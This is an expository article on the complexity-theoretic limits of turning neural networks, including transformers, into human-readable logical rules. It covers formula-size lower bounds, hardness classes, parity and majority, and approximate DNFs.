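# Complexity-theoretic limits on compressing neural network behaviour into human-readable rules

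## What it means to explain a network by rules

Rule extraction means replacing a trained neural network with logical rules that a person can read, such as "refuse the loan if income is low and debt is high". The idea is older than deep learning. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on it, the earliest from 1988, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks.

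Computational complexity theory studies how the time, memory and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It applies to rule extraction because a network on a real computer uses numbers of finite precision. The network's input and output are therefore strings of bits, and some logical expression computes exactly what the network computes. Theorems about how short a logical expression can be, how long it takes to shorten one, and how to tell whether two are equivalent then carry over to networks.

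### One unit, written out in full

A Boolean function takes bits, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and returns one bit. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, a single unit with three binary inputs A, B and C. The unit multiplies the inputs by the weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 0.52. A unit that compares a weighted sum with a fixed value is called a threshold gate. Three bits have only eight settings, so a truth table can list them all.

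| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The table does not include the exact weights. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 would produce the same last column, and so the same function.

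Each row with output 1 is already a rule. A term is an AND of variables or negated variables, and a DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of terms, in effect a list of if-then rules for the answer "yes". Copying out the four rows gives four terms of three variables each. Merging overlapping rows gives something shorter:

(A AND B) OR (A AND NOT C) OR (B AND NOT C)

In words, the output is 1 when at least two of the conditions "A", "B" and "not C" hold.

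A Boolean formula is any expression built from variables with AND, OR and NOT in which no intermediate result serves twice. Its size is the number of occurrences of variables, so the DNF above has size 6. Pulling out a common factor brings that down to 5:

(A AND B) OR (NOT C AND (A OR B))

No formula of size 4 can compute this function. All three variables matter, so in a formula of size 4 two of them would occur exactly once. The branches containing those two variables would meet at a single gate, which is either an AND or an OR regardless of the third variable's value. But fixing the third variable at one value leaves an AND of the other two conditions, and fixing it at the other value leaves an OR, so the gate would have to be both. Theorists call this kind of argument a lower bound. It rules out every shorter formula without checking each one.

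A decision tree computes the same outputs by testing one variable at a time and branching on the result. One tree for this unit tests C, then A, then B if the output is not yet determined. The size of a tree is its number of leaves, the endpoints that give an output, and this one has six. Again, no smaller tree works, because whichever variable comes first, each branch still has to compute an AND or an OR of two conditions, which takes three leaves.

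The remaining form is the circuit, which also combines variables with AND, OR and NOT but can use an intermediate result many times. Networks are naturally circuits. Shi and colleagues turn each unit into a small circuit and join these along the network's own connections. Converting the circuit into a formula means writing out each shared result again wherever it is used. If every unit feeds two units in the next layer and their outputs meet again further on, ten layers can turn one expression into 1,024 copies. Much of the difficulty of rule extraction arises because the network is a circuit, while people want an explanation that looks more like a formula or a tree.

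Ordinary networks take numbers instead of single bits, but each number is a short string of bits. In *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023) proved that, for a fixed number format, a network translates into a program of Boolean rules whose size grows in proportion to the number of units and connections. The rules refer to one another's results, so the program is a circuit in the sense above. The three authors also remark that a single Boolean function trivially suffices for any network with finitely many inputs and one output, if the function's size doesn't matter. A longer output needs one function per bit. A network that reads 100 numbers of 16 bits each has a truth table with 2¹⁶⁰⁰ rows.

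The same holds for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) match fixed-precision transformers with two logics whose formulas can refer to earlier positions in a text. The two logics can express the same things, but translating a formula from one into the other makes it exponentially longer. The length of a rule is therefore defined only once we choose the language it is written in.

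### Faithful, and to what

A rule is exactly faithful to a network if it gives the same output as the network on every input. It is approximately faithful, or ε-close, if the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The error rate can depend heavily on that distribution. For the unit above, the rule "A OR B" is wrong on a quarter of inputs if all eight are equally likely, never wrong if C is always 0, and wrong half the time if C is always 1.

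Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, which compares a rule's answers with the true answers instead of the network's. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured both while simplifying models that were already transparent, each a single equation over a table's columns. On a credit-default dataset, they kept the direction of each column's effect but discarded its strength. The simplified rule detected defaults as well as the original equation (0.381 against 0.380 on their performance score), but it ranked applicants differently, with a rank correlation of 0.744, where 1 would mean the same order. Someone who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference and taken the rule for a description of the original model.

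### Size and vocabulary

Complexity theorems are about the size of a rule rather than its readability, which is what readers care about. Jaakkola (2026) argues in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions* that size can serve as a measure of readability. An exactly faithful rule has to describe the behaviour on all inputs, so all such rules have the same content. Only the ease of understanding the rule can be improved, and size is one natural measure of that.

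Formula size is a rough measure of how easily people can understand a rule. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply lists of if-then rules about which recipes or medicines to recommend to aliens, a subject nobody could know about beforehand. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did, although formula size counts the repetitions. The paper also cites earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports doubts that experts prefer shorter rules at all. Preferences also vary between readers. In the small survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues, people from finance mostly chose a verbal rule about which quantities are high or low, while machine-learning researchers mostly chose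 forms that count points or conditions.

None of this weakens the negative theorems much. Experiments would have to show whether a formula of size 7 is easier to read than one of size 5, but nobody will follow a formula of size one billion, and lower bounds are usually about differences on that scale. Positive results are more open to doubt, because a proof that a formula of size 50 exists does not show that anyone can use it. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that puts the limit on what people can follow at four or five interacting variables.

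The size of a rule also depends on the vocabulary, the set of basic conditions that rules can use. If the vocabulary includes the condition "at least two of A, B and not C", the rule for the unit shrinks to size 1. If it includes "the network outputs 1", every network has a rule of size 1, but that rule explains nothing. A network's description is therefore short only relative to a particular vocabulary. For language models, the natural conditions are features that the network has learned, and describing those features adds to the length of the explanation.

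Rules of this kind need yes-or-no conditions, so even for tables of numbers somebody has to choose cut-off points, and that choice can affect how well the rules perform. When Lumadjeng and colleagues split each retained column of a loan dataset at its median and gave points for each condition, the performance score fell from 0.885 to 0.329, compared with roughly 0.10 for guessing. They deliberately fixed the cut-offs instead of tuning them, so better conditions might have lost less. In *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024), Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues computed their conditions from the data and found short formulas that were about as accurate as standard black-box classifiers across seven datasets.

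### One decision or all of them

So far "explanation" has meant a global explanation, which covers the network's behaviour on all inputs. A local explanation covers a single decision. In *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022), Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues define both. The global task is to find the smallest formula equivalent to a given formula. The local task is to find, for one input and its output, the smallest formula that is true of that input and guarantees the same output for every other input it is true of.

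When A, B and C all equal 1, the local explanation for the unit's output is "A AND B". Those two values are a sufficient reason because they fix the output whatever C is. The decision tree described earlier tests all three variables on this input, so even a rule-based model's explanation can be longer than necessary. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) points out that the excess can be arbitrarily large in larger trees.

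Whether a single decision is easier to explain than a network's overall behaviour depends on what counts as an explanation. Koriche and Bounia look for a small set of input features that mostly determines the output, without spelling out the rule. Finding the best set of a given size for one decision of a neural network is intractable in general. Finding a nearly optimal set for the network's average behaviour is feasible if the set is small, the features vary independently, and one can run the network on chosen inputs.

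### Four questions, three kinds of access

The question of whether rules can explain a network includes at least four separate questions: whether a short, faithful description exists, whether an algorithm can find it in reasonable time, whether anyone can check a proposed description against the network, and whether a person can follow it. The answers can differ. For example, a short description may exist that no fast algorithm can find, and someone may guess it correctly without anyone being able to confirm it. Theorems address the first three questions, while the fourth needs experiments like those of Lage and colleagues.

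Finding and checking also depend on what the investigator has to work with:

- Random examples: a record of inputs, drawn from some distribution, together with the network's outputs. This is the setting of PAC learning, where the aim is to find, with high probability, a rule that is ε-close to the unknown function.
- Queries: the ability to run the network on inputs of one's own choosing, without seeing inside.
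- Weights: the network itself, including every internal activation, which is also called white-box access.

A function that depends on only a few of its many variables illustrates the gap between examples and queries. With queries, a learner can take two inputs that produce different outputs and change one into the other a bit at a time. At some step the output switches, and the function depends on the bit changed at that step. Random examples almost never include two inputs that differ in a single bit. Koriche and Bounia report that from uniformly random examples, the best known algorithms for finding k relevant variables among d take time that grows like d raised to a constant fraction of k, while queries make the problem tractable.

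Access to the weights gives the most information, because anyone who has them can also run the network. Rule-extraction researchers also distinguish between using a network's internals and only running it. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods that treat the network as a black box "pedagogical" and methods that build rules unit by unit from its internals "decompositional".

### What a hardness theorem means

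Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast method. Three larger classes recur in the theory of rules, and the unit above is enough to introduce them.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One example is deciding whether a network outputs 1 on at least one input. With n input bits there are 2ⁿ inputs to try, but anyone who has found one that works, such as A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, can prove the answer is yes by running the network on it once. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP.

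A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One such problem is whether the rule "A OR B" matches the unit on every input. The answer is no, because on the input A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 the rule gives 1 and the unit gives 0. A "yes" answer has no such obvious proof, because it would have to rule out a counterexample among all 2ⁿ inputs. The hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete.

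Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") contains problems that combine an NP guess with a coNP check. One example is deciding whether any formula of size at most 4 is equivalent to the unit. This requires guessing a formula and then confirming that it has no counterexample, so even a correct guess leaves a coNP problem to solve. For this unit, the answer is no at size 4 and yes at size 5. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most researchers believe they are harder than anything in NP.

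Proofs of hardness usually work by reduction, which means translating a known hard problem into the new one. Shi and colleagues use a reduction to study whether flipping some number of input bits can change a classifier's output. They start from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a DNF is true on every input. They add a new variable to the DNF with an OR, and choose a starting input where that variable is 1, so the output is true. If the original DNF is always true, no set of flips changes the output. If it is false on some input, setting the new variable to 0 and the other variables to match that input makes the output false. A fast method for the flipping problem would therefore also solve the DNF problem quickly.

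The conclusion that these problems have no fast method rests on the assumption that P does not equal NP, which nobody has proved. If the two were equal, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ would also equal P, and all the problems above would have fast methods. Lower bounds on size, like the argument that ruled out formulas of size 4, often need no such assumption.

The theorem is also limited to the worst case. It rules out a fast method that handles all inputs, but it does not imply that any particular network is hard to explain. That claim would not make sense for a single network, because there is always a program that simply prints the right rule for it. Restricting the inputs can also change how hard the problem is. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) lists the known results for finding a shortest equivalent formula when the input is an AND of ORs. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general,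 NP-complete if each OR contains at most one variable without a NOT, and solvable in polynomial time if each OR contains at most two variables.

Practical results also give reason for caution in applying worst-case limits. Binarized networks, in which every unit outputs a single bit, translate directly into Boolean formulas. Checking their properties is hard in the worst case, but *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) reports that general-purpose solvers for NP problems could handle such networks with thousands of inputs and units.

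## How large an exact set of rules must be

The argument that rules out formulas of size 4 for the three-input unit is specific to that unit. A counting argument from the 1940s gives a lower bound for almost every function. It relies on no unproved assumptions and, with a small change, also applies to networks.

### Counting the short formulas

A truth table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n variables. There are far fewer short formulas. *Boolean function complexity*, a set of lecture notes by Saurabh (2019), gives the counting argument, which Riordan and Shannon published in 1942.

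Start by pushing every NOT down to the variables, since NOT (A AND B) equals (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and likewise with AND and OR exchanged. This leaves the size unchanged. A formula of size t is now a branching tree with t leaves, and writing one down involves three choices:

- the shape of the tree, with at most 4^(t−1) possibilities;
- AND or OR at each of the t − 1 branching points, which gives 2^(t−1) possibilities;
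- a variable or a negated variable at each leaf, which gives (2n)^t possibilities.

Multiplying these gives fewer than (16n)^t formulas, and the bound still holds when all the shorter ones are included. If (16n)^t is smaller than 2^(2ⁿ), some function has no formula of size t or less. Taking logarithms shows that covering every function requires formulas of size at least 2ⁿ / log₂(16n), which is about 126,000 for 20 variables. Formulas of size up to 125,000 cover fewer than one in 2^8000 of the functions of 20 variables.

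The bound is close to the best possible, because Lupanov showed in 1960 that every function has a formula of size about 2ⁿ / log₂ n. Circuits, which can reuse intermediate results, need about 2ⁿ / n gates, so for a typical function of 20 variables reuse saves only a factor of four or five. The enormous savings from reuse occur in functions with a lot of structure. Much less has been proved about how hard particular functions are. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, give the best circuit lower bound for any explicitly described function as about 3.1n gates.

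### From all functions to networks

Networks of a given size can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. For example, a network that reads 1,600 input bits and has a billion 16-bit weights occupies P = 16 billion bits. There are therefore at most 2^P such networks, compared with 2^(2^1600) functions of 1,600 bits. Each of these networks can be described in about P bits, by its weights and a fixed program that runs networks of that architecture. Shannon's bound for arbitrary functions therefore does not apply to any of them.

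The same counting works inside the family, though. Suppose the possible weight settings give M different functions. There are fewer than 2^(b+1) strings of at most b bits, so descriptions at least 11 bits shorter than log₂ M can cover fewer than one function in a thousand. This holds whether the descriptions are DNFs, decision trees or English sentences, provided the way of reading them is fixed in advance.

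How much this rules out depends on how close log₂ M is to P. Different weights can give the same function, as with the two sets of weights for the three-input unit. Reordering the units in a hidden layer also leaves the function unchanged, but for a layer of 1,000 units this wastes only about 8,500 of the 16 million bits in a 1,000-by-1,000 table of 16-bit weights. Excess precision can waste much more. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows that, however many digits each weight has, threshold circuits with s gates and n inputs compute at most 2^(O(s(n+s)²)) functions, where O hides a constant factor.

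In some families of networks, every allowed setting of the weights computes a different function. The networks in one such family share the same K hidden units, each of which outputs 1 on a different input and 0 on all others. The output unit gives each hidden unit a weight of 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least 1. The 2^K settings of these weights compute 2^K different functions, so most of the functions have no description much shorter than K bits. A network like this is a lookup table, and a trained model contains something similar to the extent that it memorizes arbitrary facts.

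The count also bounds formula size for a family of this kind. Writing a formula over 1,600 variables takes a little under 15 bits per variable occurrence. If the 16 billion bits of the network above were incompressible, its smallest formula would contain about one billion variable occurrences.

The counting argument applies to most members of a family, but training picks out one member, which may be very compressible. If the training run is reproducible, the training program, data and random seed regenerate the weights exactly. When together they take fewer bits than the weights, they are a shorter description of the network, though not a set of rules.

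### Parity and majority as lists of rules

Hard functions for DNFs are easy to name, although the counting argument does not identify any. One is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1.

Jukna proves in *Boolean Function Complexity* that a DNF for the parity of n variables needs at least 2^(n−1) terms. If a term that is true on some input left out a variable, flipping that variable would keep the term true, so the DNF would still output 1. But the flip would change the number of ones by one, making parity 0. Every term that is true on some input must therefore mention all n variables, which makes it true on exactly one input. Half of the 2^n inputs have an odd number of ones, and the DNF needs a separate term for each.

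For 21 bits that means 1,048,576 rules with 21 conditions each. No function of 21 bits needs more rules than this. The inputs form 1,048,576 pairs that differ only in the last bit, and each pair needs at most one rule, because a rule that leaves out the last bit covers both inputs.

Yet a very small network computes parity. Its kth hidden unit outputs 1 when at least k inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and its output unit adds up the hidden units with weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. The sum is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For 21 inputs, this network has 22 units.

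Parity also has short formulas. Split the input into two halves with parities L and R. The overall parity is (L AND NOT R) OR (NOT L AND R), and the same step works inside each half, down to single bits. Each step writes out both halves twice, and for 21 bits the result has size 496. A theorem of Khrapchenko, cited by Jukna, shows that little improvement is possible. A formula's size is at least the product of two averages: the average number of single-bit flips that change the output among inputs with output 1, and the same average among inputs with output 0. In parity every flip changes the output, so both averages equal the number of bits, and the bound for 21 bits is 441.

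A circuit for parity is smaller still, with 3(n − 1) gates, or 60 for 21 bits, if NOT gates are not counted. Kopparty (2020) points out in *Lower Bounds for Formula Size* that parity has a formula of size n if the language has a gate for "exactly one of these two".

Majority also needs a large DNF. For odd n it is 1 when at least (n+1)/2 of the inputs are 1, so for 21 inputs it needs 11 ones. A term that is true on an input with exactly 11 ones must include all 11 of the variables that are 1. If it left one out, changing that variable to 0 would leave ten ones, and the term would still be true although majority is 0. Any other input with exactly 11 ones has a 0 in at least one of those places, which makes the term false, so each such input needs a different term. A DNF for majority on 21 inputs therefore needs one term for every way of choosing 11 variables out of 21, which is 352,716 terms,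 and that many are enough.

The rule "at least 11 of the 21 conditions hold" computes the same function and is easy to follow. It is a single threshold gate with all weights equal to 1. A better rule language can shorten the rules for parity, majority or any other particular function, but by the counting argument, no language can shorten the descriptions of most functions in a rich family.

### Why a few more layers do not rescue parity

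A DNF has two layers of gates, a row of ANDs feeding one OR. If rules may refer to the results of other rules, there are more layers, and parity needs far fewer gates. For example, 100 bits can be split into ten blocks of ten. The overall parity is then an OR of 512 terms, each an AND of the ten block parities, some of them negated. Each block parity, and each negated one, is itself an AND of 512 ORs, and these ANDs merge with the ANDs of the terms above them. The resulting three-layer circuit has 10,753 gates, while a DNF needs 2^99 terms, about 6 × 10²⁹.

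With d layers, the same idea reduces the size to roughly 2 raised to the power n^(1/(d−1)). Håstad proved in 1986 that this is optimal for every fixed d, up to constants in the exponent. So with a fixed number of layers, the size still grows faster than any power of n.

The main tool in the proof is the switching lemma, which describes what happens to a DNF when someone fixes most of its variables at random. If the terms are short, most of them quickly become false, and if any one becomes true, so does the whole DNF. Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, states that if each term has at most w variables and a fraction σ < 1/5 of all variables stays free, the remaining formula needs a decision tree deeper than q questions with probability at most (10σw)^q. With terms of five variables and one variable in a hundred left free, the chance of needing more than ten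 questions is at most 1 in 1,024.

A shallow decision tree is easy to write either as an OR of short ANDs or as an AND of short ORs. The proof uses this to "switch" each OR of ANDs in the bottom two layers of a circuit to an AND of ORs. The gate above is also an AND, so the two merge and the circuit loses a layer. If the original circuit is small enough, a single random choice of which inputs to fix, and to what values, works for all its bottom gates at once. Repeating this leaves a DNF with short terms. However, fixing some of the inputs of parity leaves parity or its negation on the rest, and every term of a DNF for either function must mention all the free variables. Once more variables remain free than a short term can contain, this is a contradiction, so the original circuit cannot have been small.

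Wesonga, directing AI coding agents, has produced a computer-checked version of the theorem for formulas and for circuits that share gates. Its explicit constants show that an asymptotic theorem can be far from giving a usable number. For three layers, the guaranteed minimum first rises above one gate at about 33 million input bits, though Wesonga does not claim that the constants are the best possible. The DNF bound of 2^(n−1), by contrast, holds exactly for every n.

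*Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (Korten, 2026) proves the bound in a new way. Håstad's proof simplifies a circuit from the inputs upwards. Researchers had looked since the 1990s for a proof that starts at the output, but had found one only for circuits of three and four layers. The new proof covers every fixed depth. It uses a game in which one player holds an input with even parity, the other holds an input with odd parity, and they exchange messages to find a position where their inputs differ. A circuit with d layers corresponds to a strategy with d rounds, and gates with fewer inputs correspond to shorter messages. Korten shows that after every round of short messages, large sets of possible inputs remain that are hard to tell apart at a few random positions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the first version of the proof on its own, with a weaker bound. Korten then improved it, and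 with a further lemma from the model the bound matches Håstad's up to constants. The required size of rules for parity is therefore unchanged. Korten hopes the method will help with deeper circuits, where much less is known.

For rule extraction, the result means that parity needs more levels of nested rules as the number of inputs grows. The growth can be slow, as in the halving formula, which has about 2 log₂ n levels, or ten for 21 bits.

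### Networks of threshold gates

Similarly, majority has formulas of polynomial size because a formula can add up the bits. Gates that work on each column separately turn three binary numbers into two with the same sum. Repeating this step reduces n numbers to two in a number of rounds proportional to log n. Adding the last two and comparing the result with the threshold takes about as many layers again. The total depth is c · log₂ n for some constant c. A tree of two-input gates with that depth has at most n^c leaves, so it is a formula of polynomial size. The same argument works with weights, because a weighted sum is also a sum of binary numbers.

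A network with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates is a stack of such sums. The functions that these networks compute at polynomial size form the class TC⁰, and by the argument above they all have polynomial-size formulas. Many networks use smooth units instead of threshold gates. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 1994 result of Maass, Schnitger and Sontag for one common smooth unit, the sigmoid. If the weights are not too large, threshold circuits of the same depth can simulate sigmoid networks with a polynomial increase in size. The rule language matters here too, because the 2026 paper also describes a function that a small two-layer sigmoid network computes but that takes exponentially many gates if the first layer may only take majority votes.

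This polynomial bound can still be very large, because its exponent grows with the number of layers. If c were 5, ten layers of 1,000 units would give a bound of 1,000^50, or 10^150. This is only an upper bound, and much smaller formulas may exist.

### Translating a transformer into logic

Transformers also have a fixed number of layers, so the same approach applies to them. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that any transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer about a text is equivalent, on texts of every length, to a single sentence of logic. They assume that the number of digits in the arithmetic grows at most logarithmically with the text's length. With a fixed number of digits, a transformer could not spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, though 16-bit numbers are enough for about 10⁸ tokens (word pieces).

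The logic has the usual quantifiers, "there is a position i such that" and "for every position i", plus a majority quantifier, "for at least half of all positions i". For example, it can describe texts made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's by requiring that at least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a.

The proof splits the transformer into embedding, attention, feedforward and output components. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute each component, and they connect copies of these circuits in the same way the transformer connects its components. The connections are so regular that a very fast program can work out any gate's type and what it connects to. A theorem from 1990 shows that threshold circuits this regular have an equivalent sentence in the logic.

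The majority quantifier is necessary. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that plain first-order logic is enough for "hard-attention" transformers, a simplified kind in which each attention head uses only the highest-scoring positions, but not for the soft attention of real models. Plain first-order logic cannot even express that a text has more b's than a's, a limitation that goes back to early work on parity and shallow circuits.

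A translation of this kind is symbolic and exactly faithful, but it doesn't make the network any smaller. The circuit can have as many gates as the number of components times the size of the largest component's circuit, and it contains all the weights. A counting argument already rules out any translation that shortens every network in a rich family. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the logical form might still be easier to interpret, but leave the question open. Their reason is that each part of a logical sentence is a condition on the text, while a transformer's modules pass along vectors with no obvious meaning. They also show that, for any input, the transformer's answer is one particular digit of the result of a single integer division. That description is exact, but exactness alone guarantees little, because the difficulty has moved into the definitions of the two integers.

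Some transformers become exponentially larger when translated into another standard logic. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compare hard-attention transformers with linear temporal logic, whose formulas connect positions in a text with words like "since" and "until". They construct small transformers that accept only a complete record of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits running from start to finish. A small transformer can check this record because each symbol only has to fit its neighbour and the matching symbol in the previous row. The record has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, but any temporal formula that accepts some text accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the formula. A formula for this task must therefore be exponentially large in n. They also prove that an exponential increase is always enough to translate a hard-attention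 transformer into this logic.

The examples that force this blow-up are far removed from practice. Even for n = 6, the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^64 symbols (about 18 billion billion), so the rule "always answer no" matches the transformer exactly on every text anyone could feed it.

A more serious problem for current language models is that they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof fails once the model's own output becomes part of its input. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, so a chain of T tokens stacks T copies of the circuit. The depth is still fixed if T is fixed, but if T grows with the length of the problem, so do the depth and the exponent in the bound on formula size. The whole chain still has a circuit about T times as large as the circuit for one pass.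 It would also have a polynomial-size formula if every polynomial-size circuit had one, but whether they all do is an open problem.

### The complexity gap theorem

All these exact translations are about as large as the network or larger. The "complexity gap theorem" in Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) looks like a proof that this is unavoidable. Rao measures a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. By this theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, then g and f differ on at least one input.

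Suppose g and f agree on every input. The shortest program for g then also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(f) is greater than K(g).

The theorem adds almost nothing to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, not of the code or weights that compute it, so two functions that agree on every input are the same function and have the same complexity. The theorem states the contrapositive, that functions with different complexities must disagree on some input, and it doesn't need the constant.

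Rao summarizes the result as showing that any explanation "significantly simpler than the original model" must differ from it somewhere. Here "simpler" refers to Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), not to the size of the network. An exact explanation can therefore be a million times shorter than the weights without contradicting the theorem. For example, if a network has a billion weights but its last layer multiplies everything by zero, K(f) is tiny and "the output is always 0" explains the network perfectly.

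Proving a real limit for a particular network requires knowing that K(f) is large. Counting shows this for most members of a rich family but not for any particular one, and there is no general way to find out. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general and that it doesn't limit how long the shortest program may run. Rao also argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. Applying that argument to a system in use also requires knowing that the system's K(f) is large, which has not been established.

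Even where K(f) is large, the gap theorem guarantees only one wrong answer, possibly among 2^1600 inputs. Rao's proof gives a stronger result for random functions of n bits. With high probability, every program up to about 18% of the length of the full truth table is wrong on at least a quarter of all inputs. Rao claims this for every program more than about n bits shorter than the table, but that is false. A program can store the correct outputs for 60% of the inputs and give whichever answer is more common among the rest. It is then far shorter than the table but wrong on at most 20% of inputs.

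## What is gained by allowing errors

An exactly faithful set of rules has to be right even on inputs where a single bit decides the output. If the rules may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the required size falls enormously for some functions and hardly at all for others. In most theorems, and in the next four subsections, all inputs are equally likely.

### Random rules for majority

An exact DNF for majority on 101 bits needs about 2 × 10²⁹ terms. *Approximation by DNF* (O'Donnell and Wimmer, 2007) proves that for any fixed ε between 0 and ½, majority on n bits has an ε-close DNF with 2^(O(√n)) terms, where the constant in the exponent depends on ε.

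*Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (Yang and Tan, 2020) describes the construction, which picks the DNF's terms at random. Each term is an AND of w randomly drawn variables, and there are (ln 2) · 2^w terms (ln 2 is about 0.69). If exactly half of an input's bits are 1, each term is true with probability 2^(−w), and the DNF outputs 1 about half the time. If the share of ones is (1 + δ)/2 instead, each term is (1 + δ)^w times as likely to be true, and the DNF outputs 0 with probability about ½ raised to the power (1 + δ)^w. On a random n-bit input, δ is typically around ±1/√n. If w is a few times √n, the DNF therefore almost always outputs 1 when ones outnumber zeros by a typical margin, and almost always outputs 0 when zeros outnumber ones by that much.

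For 101 bits and w = 20, this takes about 727,000 terms, and the result is wrong on about 17% of inputs on average. At least one choice of terms does as well as the average. Most of the errors are on close votes. The random DNF is wrong 43% of the time on inputs with 51 ones, but only about 1% of the time on inputs with 41. Doubling w roughly halves the overall error, but takes a million times as many terms.

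Amano (2009) showed in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* that using d layers lowers the exponent in the circuit size further, from order √n to order n^(1/(2d−2)), which is the fourth root of n for three layers. O'Donnell and Wimmer had already proved that no circuit with d layers can do better, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Parity stays exponential

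Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, built an ε-close DNF for parity with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms. For ε = ¼, the DNF splits the bits into two halves and outputs 1 if at least one half has an odd number of ones. If the overall parity is 1, exactly one half is odd and the output is right. If the overall parity is 0, the halves are both even or both odd, and the output is wrong when both are odd, which happens on a quarter of all inputs. For 21 bits this DNF has 1,536 terms, compared with 1,048,576 for exact parity.

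The error can be halved by splitting the bits a second way that cuts across the first, and requiring each split to have a half with an odd number of 1s. Each term then has to include three quarters of the bits. At an error rate of 1%, the terms include 98% of the bits. Blais and Tan prove that a term this long is unavoidable, because any DNF that is ε-close to parity on n bits contains a term with at least (1 − 2ε)n conditions.

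Even with 25% error, the rules for parity on 101 bits are therefore still too long for a person to read. At that error rate, the construction has about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ terms, and the lower bound of Blais and Tan is about four trillion. Short rules can only barely beat guessing. Hirahara (2017) constructs an AND of 5,120 ORs for 100 bits in *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two*, but this formula is right on only 50.1% of inputs.

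### Why single-bit changes matter

The difference between the two functions comes from their sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped. For parity, it is n at every input. For majority, the average over all inputs is only about √(2n/π), which Bun (2022) derives in the lecture notes *Central Limit Theorem and Majority*. For 101 bits, that is about 8. The inputs with 50 or 51 ones, 16% of the total, have 51 sensitive bits each, and all the others have none.

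A DNF with short terms has low average sensitivity. When it outputs 1, some term is true, and only flipping a variable in that term can change the output to 0. An input with output 1 therefore has at most w sensitive bits, where w is the length of the longest term. Every flip that changes the output links an input with output 1 to one with output 0, so if the two kinds are equally common, the average sensitivity over all inputs is also at most w. Blais and Tan cite a theorem of Amano that gives the same bound for every DNF.

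A small fraction of errors lowers the average sensitivity of parity only slightly. Changing the output on one input changes that input's sensitivity by at most n and the sensitivity of each of its n neighbours by at most 1. Changing a fraction ε of the outputs therefore lowers the average sensitivity by at most 2εn. A DNF that is ε-close to parity still has average sensitivity of at least (1 − 2ε)n, so it needs a term with at least (1 − 2ε)n literals.

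The bound on length also implies that a DNF approximating parity needs many terms. Lovett and Zhang (2018), in *DNF sparsification beyond sunflowers*, describe it as folklore that small DNFs are close to DNFs with short terms. A term with k conditions is true on one input in 2^k, so deleting every term with 17 or more conditions from a DNF of 1,000 terms changes the output on less than 1% of inputs. If a small DNF approximated parity, deleting its long terms would leave a DNF with only short terms that still approximated parity fairly well, which would contradict the bound on length.

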